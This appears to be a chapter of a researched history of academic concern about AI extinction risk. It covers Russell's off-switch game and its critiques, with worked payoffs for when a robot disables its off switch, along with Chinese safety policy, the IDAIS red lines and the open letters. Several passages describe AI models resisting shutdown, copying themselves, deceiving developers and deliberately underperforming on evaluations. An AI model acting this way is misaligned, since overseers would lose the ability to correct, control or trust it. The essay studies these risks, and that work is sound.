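*Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes Russell as asking only for a convincing argument that the possibility of AI ending the world was "more-than-infinitesimal". That standard is too low by itself, because many imaginary disasters would meet it. Russell did not claim to have proved that AI would end the world, but his argument was stronger than this standard required, because it gave a reason to expect trouble from capable systems in general.

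Russell had already recognised the problem, but recent progress made it more urgent to him and affected when he spoke out. Shortly before he went public, a neural network from DeepMind had learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he told Quanta Magazine. He had also told GiveWell that the case for putting the subject off was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier. He thought the Atari system lacked important abilities, such as planning in large steps like "unlock the door". But he could name only two or three such gaps, and was not sure that any major obstacle to human-level AI would remain once researchers had closed them.

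### A letter that sceptics could sign

In January 2015 Russell drafted the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and was the first to sign it. The letter recommends more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Sutskever also signed.

Several people who later argued against the fear of extinction also signed the letter. They included Oren Etzioni; Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote the Noema essay with the three Mila researchers eight years later; and Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's predictions in 2026. The letter does not mention extinction or loss of control, and it describes the research as a mixture of economics, law, philosophy, computer security and AI, so someone who only wanted more reliable self-driving cars could sign it in good conscience.

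The signatures are therefore poor evidence that deep learning's leaders accepted Russell's argument in 2015, but they do show that a professor could call for safety research without isolating himself. Elon Musk, the 37th signatory, soon funded a grant programme, and about 300 research groups had applied by the end of March.

### A centre at Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy (2016) announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with Russell as its head. Three other Berkeley professors joined him: the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Two professors at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan were also involved. The centre planned to study how machines could learn human values from sources such as text and video, and what to do about inconsistent values.

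Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year. He had roughly $2.1 million from other sources, most of it spread over ten years, but had already committed much of that or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding.

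Philanthropy therefore explains why Berkeley got a centre in 2016, but not why Russell was worried. It may also explain some of the interest among younger researchers, since Open Philanthropy wanted the centre to make it easier for them to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019).

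### The off-switch game

The centre's best-known early result grew out of an idea Russell had in 2014, that the purpose of AI should be to improve human experience. Quanta Magazine (2020) reports that a conversation with Nick Bostrom a few months later helped him see how a machine might find out what that required.

The method was inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had developed in 1998 and refined with Andrew Ng. The program observes a person's behaviour and infers what reward the person seems to be pursuing, rather than being given a reward to earn. A household robot that sees someone grind beans every morning, for example, should infer that the person values coffee. In *Human Compatible*, Russell turned the idea into three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them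 from human behaviour.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to examine how this uncertainty affects a machine's incentives. A robot's objective is to benefit a person, but it does not know whether an action it is considering will do so. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off.

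Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which.

| Robot's choice | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Acting gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action only when it is bad. The incentive to leave the switch alone is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, which is 6 − 0 = 6 here.

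Now suppose a designer has given the robot a fixed objective by which the action is definitely worth +10. The person still presses the switch 40% of the time. By that objective, acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth only 6, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. Russell often says "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a robot can't achieve its objective once it has been switched off.

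Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always chooses correctly, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which cannot make a rational decision worse on average. But the incentive to wait weakens as the robot grows more confident. If it gives the action a 99% chance of being good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, and this difference of 0.2 disappears at 100%.

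### What the game assumes

A small incentive is fragile because people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to a person who sometimes chooses wrongly. If the person errs with probability q, waiting in the first example is worth

0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.4 × q × 20 = 6 − 14q.

Waiting is worth more than switching off, which is worth zero, until the person errs about 43% of the time. For the robot that is 99% confident, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1q, where q is the person's error rate. That beats acting at once only if the person errs less than 2% of the time.

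A robot is sometimes right to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident in a mistaken view of the world could treat a competent adult the same way. Designers cannot simply make robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. A later analysis, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), also finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

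People most need an off switch when a machine's programming has gone wrong, and in that case the proof may not apply. Carey (2017) makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a game of his own. The machine can take a safe action worth 1, or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows what the gamble is worth and can advise the machine. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A machine with this error gambles whatever the person advises.

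Disaster then strikes in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The machine can never gain more than 2, so the expected value is negative however the person plays. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine ignores that too. If the designers force the machine to obey the command, the person can achieve an expected value of 0.9, but this advantage disappears if the machine can avoid situations in which the command works. Carey had support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long doubted that this problem had an easy solution. His example is artificial, but it shows a real weakness in a machine that is uncertain about what the person wants but treats an incorrect formula as completely certain.

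Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the machine can learn about the person's preferences only by waiting for the person's decision. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. A system trained on much of what people have written would have plenty of other sources.

The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, which is unlikely with a very capable machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) dropped that assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which system the code is for, and only the user knows which system the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely.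 Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a value of −5, and old code on the new system is worth −1.

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without consulting a perfectly rational user, because doing so benefits the user. This does little harm when the worst outcome is a crashed computer. With higher stakes, a person would have trouble telling such an assistant from one that had stopped asking because its objective was wrong. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less.

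These objections leave Russell's diagnosis mostly intact, since a machine that is certain of a wrong objective still has a reason to resist correction. They weaken his remedy more, because uncertainty helps only if it covers the right things and lasts. Russell himself told Quanta Magazine that people behave so irrationally that a machine might struggle to infer their preferences, and that those preferences change.

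### Why deep learning researchers were slow to take it up

When *Human Compatible* came out, most computer scientists still scoffed at the idea of artificial general intelligence, according to the NZ Herald. Bengio was more receptive, telling Quanta Magazine in 2020 that Russell's ideas were "making their way into the minds of the AI community" and that deep learning could implement them, given more research.

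Russell and his colleagues' work was hard to apply to neural networks, partly because it used decision theory. The robot in the off-switch game has an explicit probability for each possible value of an action. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, and nobody could identify which ones represented its uncertainty about what people wanted, so a doctoral student could accept the proof and still not know what to change in a training program.

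Russell also belonged to a different part of the field. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews by Martin Ford, he said equating deep learning with AI was "a huge mistake". In 2020 he told the Carnegie Council that the neural network community felt it was on the rise, but that many AI researchers still worked on representation and reasoning. Deep learning researchers may have paid less attention to a warning from someone who thought their method was only part of the answer.

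The mathematics and the rivalry are only part of the explanation. Abbeel, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", was a prominent deep learning researcher who also worked at OpenAI. Bengio understood the argument but carried on as before, partly because he thought dangerous machines were a long way off. A version of the proof that used neural networks would probably have made little difference to people like him until the models improved.

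### Carrying the problem into deep learning

In June 2020 Critch, then at the Berkeley centre, and David Krueger, then at Mila, published a long research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They blamed science fiction and the fact that computer scientists had no custom of writing about harm. They also noted that most work relevant to human survival helps with smaller problems too, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those problems. Publications from this period may therefore understate how many people were worried.

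Critch and Krueger addressed researchers who were already interested in existential risk, and did not try to show that extinction was likely. They said that the AI systems of 2020 posed no such risk. They described 29 research directions, with possible harmful side effects for each, and organised them by how many people and machines were involved. The off-switch game involves one person and one machine, but a technique that keeps one machine obedient to one person may not help when thousands of companies run competing machines.

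Russell came to share this criticism of his own simplification. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) wrote that it was "not enough" to treat humanity as one player and its machines as another. In their main example, which is close to what Duvenaud feared in Toronto, automated companies trade mostly with one another until the whole network can run without people.

Steinhardt, the student in the 2014 conversation, found a more direct way into deep learning. He co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" two years after hearing Russell describe the lack of a technical framework, and he later became a professor of statistics at Berkeley. There he and Dawn Song, a computer security specialist, supervised the doctoral student Dan Hendrycks. The three worked with others on tests that AI companies later used widely, including MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions. In 2021 the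 best model they tried solved about 7% of the problems.

That summer Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted how fast AI would improve. They expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13% by June 2022. It reached 50%, as he reported in "AI Forecasting: One Year In". This is unusually good evidence that AI had improved faster than expected, because the forecasters wrote down their predictions in advance. The result came five months before ChatGPT. Steinhardt was already working on safety, so the result could only change how soon he expected trouble.

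Hendrycks wanted safety research to work like the rest of machine learning, with problems that researchers could turn into tests and scores. In "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), he, Steinhardt and two co-authors from Google and OpenAI proposed work on making models withstand unusual or hostile inputs, detecting hidden behaviour in them, aligning them, and protecting the systems around them from attack. A student could start on any of these with an existing neural network. However, a better score need not mean a safer model, since a more capable model may do better on many tests for reasons unrelated to safety.

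In 2022, the year he finished his doctorate, Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety with Oliver Zhang. It offered researchers computing power and training, and in 2023 it published the statement on extinction risk. Like LawZero in Montreal, it grew out of a university group but could pursue its goals without persuading a whole department.

Song came to AI risk through computer security. In 2018 she and colleagues showed that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign. Security researchers assume that someone will try to make a system fail, so they can worry about catastrophic misuse without believing that machines will develop goals of their own. Sceptical colleagues may therefore find her reasons for concern easier to accept than Russell's.

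### How much of Berkeley works on safety?

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, the university's main AI laboratory, has reported having more than 50 faculty members. Russell, Dragan, Song and Steinhardt have clearly done substantial research on catastrophic risk or on keeping AI under human control. If all four count as members, they make up at most 8% of the laboratory's faculty. If another four do closely related work on security, robustness or interpretability, the share rises to about 16%. This rough estimate puts Berkeley somewhat ahead of Mila but far from a majority.

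More of the faculty worry about catastrophic AI risk than work on it. In 2024, five Berkeley professors, Abbeel, Trevor Darrell, Dragan, Russell and Song, published "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" in *Science* with Bengio and Hinton. Abbeel is best known for robot learning and Darrell for computer vision, and both have mostly worked on making AI more capable.

The teaching has changed in a similar way. In 2018 Critch and Russell taught a graduate course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, then an unusual subject for a computer science department. By 2024 Song was teaching safety as part of a course on large language models.

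A count of current professors excludes people who have left. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was lead author on "The Off-Switch Game", became a professor at MIT. In 2024, Dragan began leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, where she could influence models that no university could afford to train.

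## Beijing and Shanghai: senior scientists and state policy

On 25 May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute with government backing, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which mentioned superintelligence by name. Few academics outside Berkeley worked on the subject at the time. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and China's two best-known universities, Tsinghua and Peking, endorsed the document that day.

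Most of the 15 principles fit the ethics and fairness framing, with clauses on privacy, discrimination, informed consent and jobs. The last one encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) praised the document for acknowledging those risks, and said it made the recent principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, look bland. But the clause does not describe what might go wrong, and it does not commit anyone to do the research.

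Three weeks later, a national committee of experts published principles for the whole country. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) includes a similar but vaguer request, to "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". Long-term risk was a respectable but minor subject for an official document in China more than three years before ChatGPT.

### When five scientists spoke up

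Zeng told the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, people had no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, they had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humans, and he thought finding one might take decades.

Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Like Zeng, he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Zhang Hongjiang, who then chaired BAAI, interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the academy's conference that June, and Hinton spoke there too. Hosting these discussions did not commit Zhang Hongjiang to a position, and his earliest clear statement on loss of control seems to be one he signed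 with other scientists in October 2023.

Andrew Yao, perhaps the most eminent computer scientist in China, won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation and moved from Princeton to Tsinghua in 2004. He had no part in the rise of deep learning, so he had no life's work in neural networks to defend.

Zhou Bowen became director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, in 2024. That July he proposed the AI-45° Law, which says that AI progress should follow the diagonal on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. He argued that most systems were well below the line because far more effort had gone into capability. Nobody has a unit for either axis, so the graph can't show how far behind safety is.

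All of them except Zeng first spoke about catastrophic risk after GPT-4, at about the same time as Bengio and Hinton, as one would expect if the models had surprised them. They also had plenty of contact with colleagues abroad. Yao had taught at American universities, both Zhangs had worked for Microsoft, and Zhou had worked for IBM. Their personal reasons are harder to identify than Bengio's because they mostly gave their reasons in documents that many people signed.

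### Five meetings

Yao, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), held at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, organised it with Russell's Berkeley centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Dawn Song from Berkeley and Roger Grosse from Toronto among those who wrote the meeting's statement.

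They asked governments to make developers register models above a certain capability level and submit to independent audits. They also wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If a system crossed an agreed red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy. Yao was milder in CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, where he said that people should "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI".

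The Beijing meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, defined the red lines. According to the statement, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

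The other four rules depend on the rule about deception. For example, a test for self-copying is unreliable if the system can recognise the test and fail it on purpose.

In Venice that September, the scientists turned to enforcement. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes three proposals, covering emergency preparedness, demonstrations of safety by developers, and independent research into safety and verification. Under the second, a developer would have to show its own government that a system would not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that an international body could eventually check how each country applies the rules, and that countries could deny market access to those that don't comply. These checks would require China and the United States to let outsiders inspect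 some of their most closely guarded technology, which is why the participants wanted research on verification.

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and Hinton and Yao took part. By then laboratories had reported models that deceived their developers in tests, and the meeting's statement focused on alignment and human control. It called for outside evaluations before release, red lines that countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

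The London meeting in April 2026 focused mainly on misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected groups with little technical skill to have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after, and listed loss of control among the broader challenges ahead. The change of emphasis may reflect a more urgent danger. It may also be tactical, because two rival governments can more easily agree to stop terrorists than to restrain their own companies.

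### A joint paper in *Science*

The first version of "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", which *Science* published in May 2024, came out four days after the Ditchley meeting ended. Its 25 authors included several of the meeting's participants. Four of the 25 worked in China: Yao; Ya-Qin Zhang; Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the national committee behind the June 2019 principles.

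On loss of control, the paper makes the familiar argument that a system with the wrong goals could gather resources until people could not stop it. It adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that plan and act on their own, and that competition could push both companies and armies to hand decisions to AI.

The authors estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety and repeated the request that a third of research budgets go to safety. They also proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches particular capabilities. For example, legislators would agree in advance that a model able to copy itself must have stronger security, and the rule would lapse if progress stalled. Someone who doubts that such a model is coming could therefore support the rule without giving up much.

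The paper is better evidence of what Yao and Xue believe than a short joint declaration, because it makes an argument that other scientists can criticize. However, it does not specify what each author contributed.

### What Chinese laboratories tested

Within the year, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could cross the first of the Beijing red lines. In "Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line" (December 2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues connected two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let them run commands on a computer, and told each to make a working copy of itself. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%.

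The researchers asked the models to copy themselves, so the experiment tested whether they could do it, not whether they would do it unprompted. The models' weights were also already on the machine, whereas a company would normally keep its models' weights out of their reach. Still, the result showed that even models well behind the best of their time could already copy themselves under these conditions.

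In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a frontier risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework defines a yellow line, which is an early warning that a dangerous capability is emerging, and a red line, which is a level of risk that nobody should accept. Under it, developers must add safeguards and restrict use once a model crosses the yellow line, and should stop if it crosses the red line.

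The laboratory's evaluations covered seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-copying and AI that does AI research without supervision. None of the models it tested crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that they were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. A few reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were in the yellow zone for deception or self-copying. These results depend on where the laboratory set its thresholds, and they would understate the danger of a model that hid its abilities.

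Later results from a separate platform that Concordia AI runs to monitor leading models are less reassuring. In posts listed on its *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### Counting the papers

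The best figures on the amount of Chinese research also come from Concordia AI. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted papers that dealt with the safety of leading models and had a substantial contribution from authors in China. It found an average of 6 a month over seven months in 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six. Concordia AI's latest report counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

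This is more than a ninefold increase in about three years, but some of it may come from how Concordia AI counts papers. The 2024 dataset included only safety research on large, advanced models or AI for science. As researchers moved from small models to large ones, the count would have gone up even if their interest in safety had not. A single month can also be unusual because papers bunch up before conference deadlines.

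The number of key research groups rose from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026. To qualify in 2024, a group needed a senior researcher who had guided at least three relevant papers. Most of the groups that year were at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and a few were at companies such as ByteDance. In 2026, 20 of the 28 were at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. Concordia AI wrote the risk framework with that laboratory, so it is not a neutral judge of it.

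The papers cover far more than loss of control. Alignment was the most common subject in 2024, but the total also included papers on watermarks for AI-generated text, deepfake detection and ways to trick chatbots. Only a fraction are relevant to the dangers that worry Yao or Zeng.

### Who moved first?

Chinese officials talked about keeping AI controllable before most scientists talked about losing control of it. In its 2017 AI plan, the government called for development that was "safe, reliable and controllable", and in 2021 Xue's committee issued ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. The 2021 requirement mainly meant that users should be able to decline an AI service or switch it off, and a description of AI escaping control came later.

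| Date | Scientists | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2019 | Beijing principles mention superintelligence | National principles mention future risks |
| July 2023 | Zeng warns the Security Council of extinction | |
| October 2023 | Ditchley statement | Xi Jinping's governance initiative asks for human control |
| March 2024 | Beijing red lines | |
| September 2024 | Venice statement | First safety framework describes AI that seeks power |
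| July 2025 | Shanghai statement and risk framework | |
| September 2025 | | Framework 2.0 |
| September 2026 | | Framework 3.0 |

TC260, a standards committee, produces the national safety governance framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 version said that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The red lines that Yao and the others had agreed on in Beijing six months earlier also covered self-copying and power-seeking. The resemblance suggests that the scientists had some influence, but both texts draw on ideas already common in the safety literature.

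*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the preface to the framework's second version, which attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including high-performance reasoning models. Bengio had given the same reason for revising his forecast.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific. It describes models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, that deliberately performed worse when they noticed an evaluation, and that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. Bengio was citing much the same evidence that month. The framework still calls innovation the "first priority", and none of its three versions is law. In its more practical guidelines on agents, from May 2026, the regulator asks developers to get better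 at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

Scientists and officials are overlapping groups. Xue and Zeng both advised the government, and Zhou runs a state-backed laboratory. In February 2025, leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. An adviser may have persuaded officials in private years before publishing, or may have spoken in public because officials were already receptive.

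Some observers think scholars have little say in policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes academics debating intensely while a cautious government mostly decides for itself. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. About eight months later, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

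### Whose safety?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and an official who promises it may be thinking of censorship. An overview of *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes how a government think tank tests chatbots for gender bias, violent content and threats to "public order and morality". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of what the Chinese state calls safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", and that the Communist Party's goals limit what scientists can do.

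*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes an essay on six kinds of AI risk that the minister of state security published in September 2026. He began with political security, because he feared that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. Lee acknowledges that China has a community concerned with loss of control, but thinks it has far less power than the security and industrial ministries. She asks who Xi thinks should have control when he calls for human control of AI.

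Talking about safety also helps China diplomatically. It got the country a seat at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and lets it present itself as a responsible power while giving up little. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Later that month Xi and President Trump agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow development.

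This is a strong reason to distrust official speeches, but it explains the technical papers less well. Fudan researchers tested whether a model can copy itself, which is of no use for censorship. Researchers at Tianjin University built an evaluation that includes power-seeking and self-awareness, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for deception. Concordia AI also left data protection and other security topics out of its count. Political aims do appear in some of the work, such as a Shanghai benchmark that scores models partly on Chinese values like harmony, but researchers who only wanted to please the government would not have needed to test for power-seeking.

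It is unclear whether the scientists' concern affects what companies do. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. The developers had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of the models, and had done so by launch for only nine. The sample goes back to 2021 and includes minor releases, and companies may test without publishing. Even so, this is a poor record for an industry whose leading scientists have asked for outside audits since 2023.

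By late 2026, Chinese companies showed signs of taking safety more seriously. Concordia AI's October brief covered a new safety department at ByteDance, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argued that they were finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. But Chinese developers still released many of their best models for anyone to download. The scientists at Ditchley had wanted operators to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line, which is impossible once thousands of strangers have downloaded it.

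## The open letters: who signed, and why

Few researchers have described their change of mind as fully as Bengio and Hinton have, but hundreds have signed open letters, which at least record names and dates. Four letters from 2023 to 2026 show which academics publicly endorsed which claims about AI.

### Six months without a bigger model

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute (FLI), which had also published Russell's 2015 letter, dated it 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, and made it public a week later. FLI asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open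 Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

FLI's letter gave reasons from both sides of the field. FLI asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda and automate all the jobs, and whether people should build minds that might replace them and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter cites Bostrom and Russell, as well as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models, whose authors soon criticised the letter.

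More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became public, according to Kahn (2023) in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. According to The Decoder, they included Bengio, Russell, three DeepMind researchers and Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University known for criticising language models. Mila publicised the signature of Bengio, its director, in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not sign.

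*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of people weeks before the letter was published, so the early signatories were not a random sample of worried researchers. Some of the people it approached must have been deciding whether to sign at about the time they first tried GPT-4.

### What the signatories told two students

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec did their study for a course project as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 from people they spoke to and the rest through online forms. Everyone they interviewed approved how the paper represented them.

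Struckman and Kupiec found that almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it warned about. They give no exact figures. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would give companies cover for being cautious. Others wanted to alert regulators.

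They worried mostly about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Many also disliked that nobody understood how the models worked. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

The sample is small and leans towards MIT, and about three-quarters of the people emailed did not contribute. Signatories who disagreed with the letter may have been especially keen to explain why they signed. Still, the interviews are a good reason not to assume that the letter's thousands of signatories feared extinction. FLI's page shows 31,810 names, and Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 within two months, but readers can't tell from either total what the signatories believed.

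Two of the interviewees also signed a statement on extinction that year. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, had spoken about propaganda and systems that optimise what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Phillip Isola, a computer vision researcher at MIT, was most worried about military use. They may have feared extinction more than they had said in the interviews, or they may have thought a risk of this size deserved attention even if it was unlikely.

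### Twenty-two words

Krueger, then at Cambridge, initiated the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, but he appears on it only as one of hundreds of signatories. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

The statement is a single 22-word sentence that places the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told The New York Times that he had kept it short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Signatories had to accept only that sentence, whereas signing the pause letter had meant endorsing many lines that Vardi rejected.

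A commenter on the LessWrong post *Statement on AI Extinction* also argues that saying little was essential to getting such an impressive list of signatories. The statement was only 22 words long, but it could still be misunderstood. According to the same discussion, the security expert Bruce Schneier later published something like a retraction, explaining that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than on the word "extinction".

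The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reports that more than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. Hinton, who had just left Google, was now among them. Bengio, Russell, Russell's co-author Peter Norvig, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had.

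### Signatures at five institutions

The Center's list includes each person's employer, so readers can compare universities. The table covers the people the Center classes as AI scientists among the first 260 or so names.

| Institution | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| University of Toronto | 10 | Hinton, David Duvenaud, Roger Grosse, Chris Maddison, Tegan Maharaj, Sheila McIlraith, Chris McIntosh, Daniel Roy, Nisarg Shah, Florian Shkurti |
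| Berkeley | 5 | Russell, Andrew Critch, Anca Dragan, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt |
| NYU | 4 | Samuel Bowman, He He, Mengye Ren, Tim Rudner |
| Stanford | 3 | Jean-Claude Latombe, Peter Norvig, Diyi Yang |
| Mila | 2 | Bengio, Foutse Khomh |

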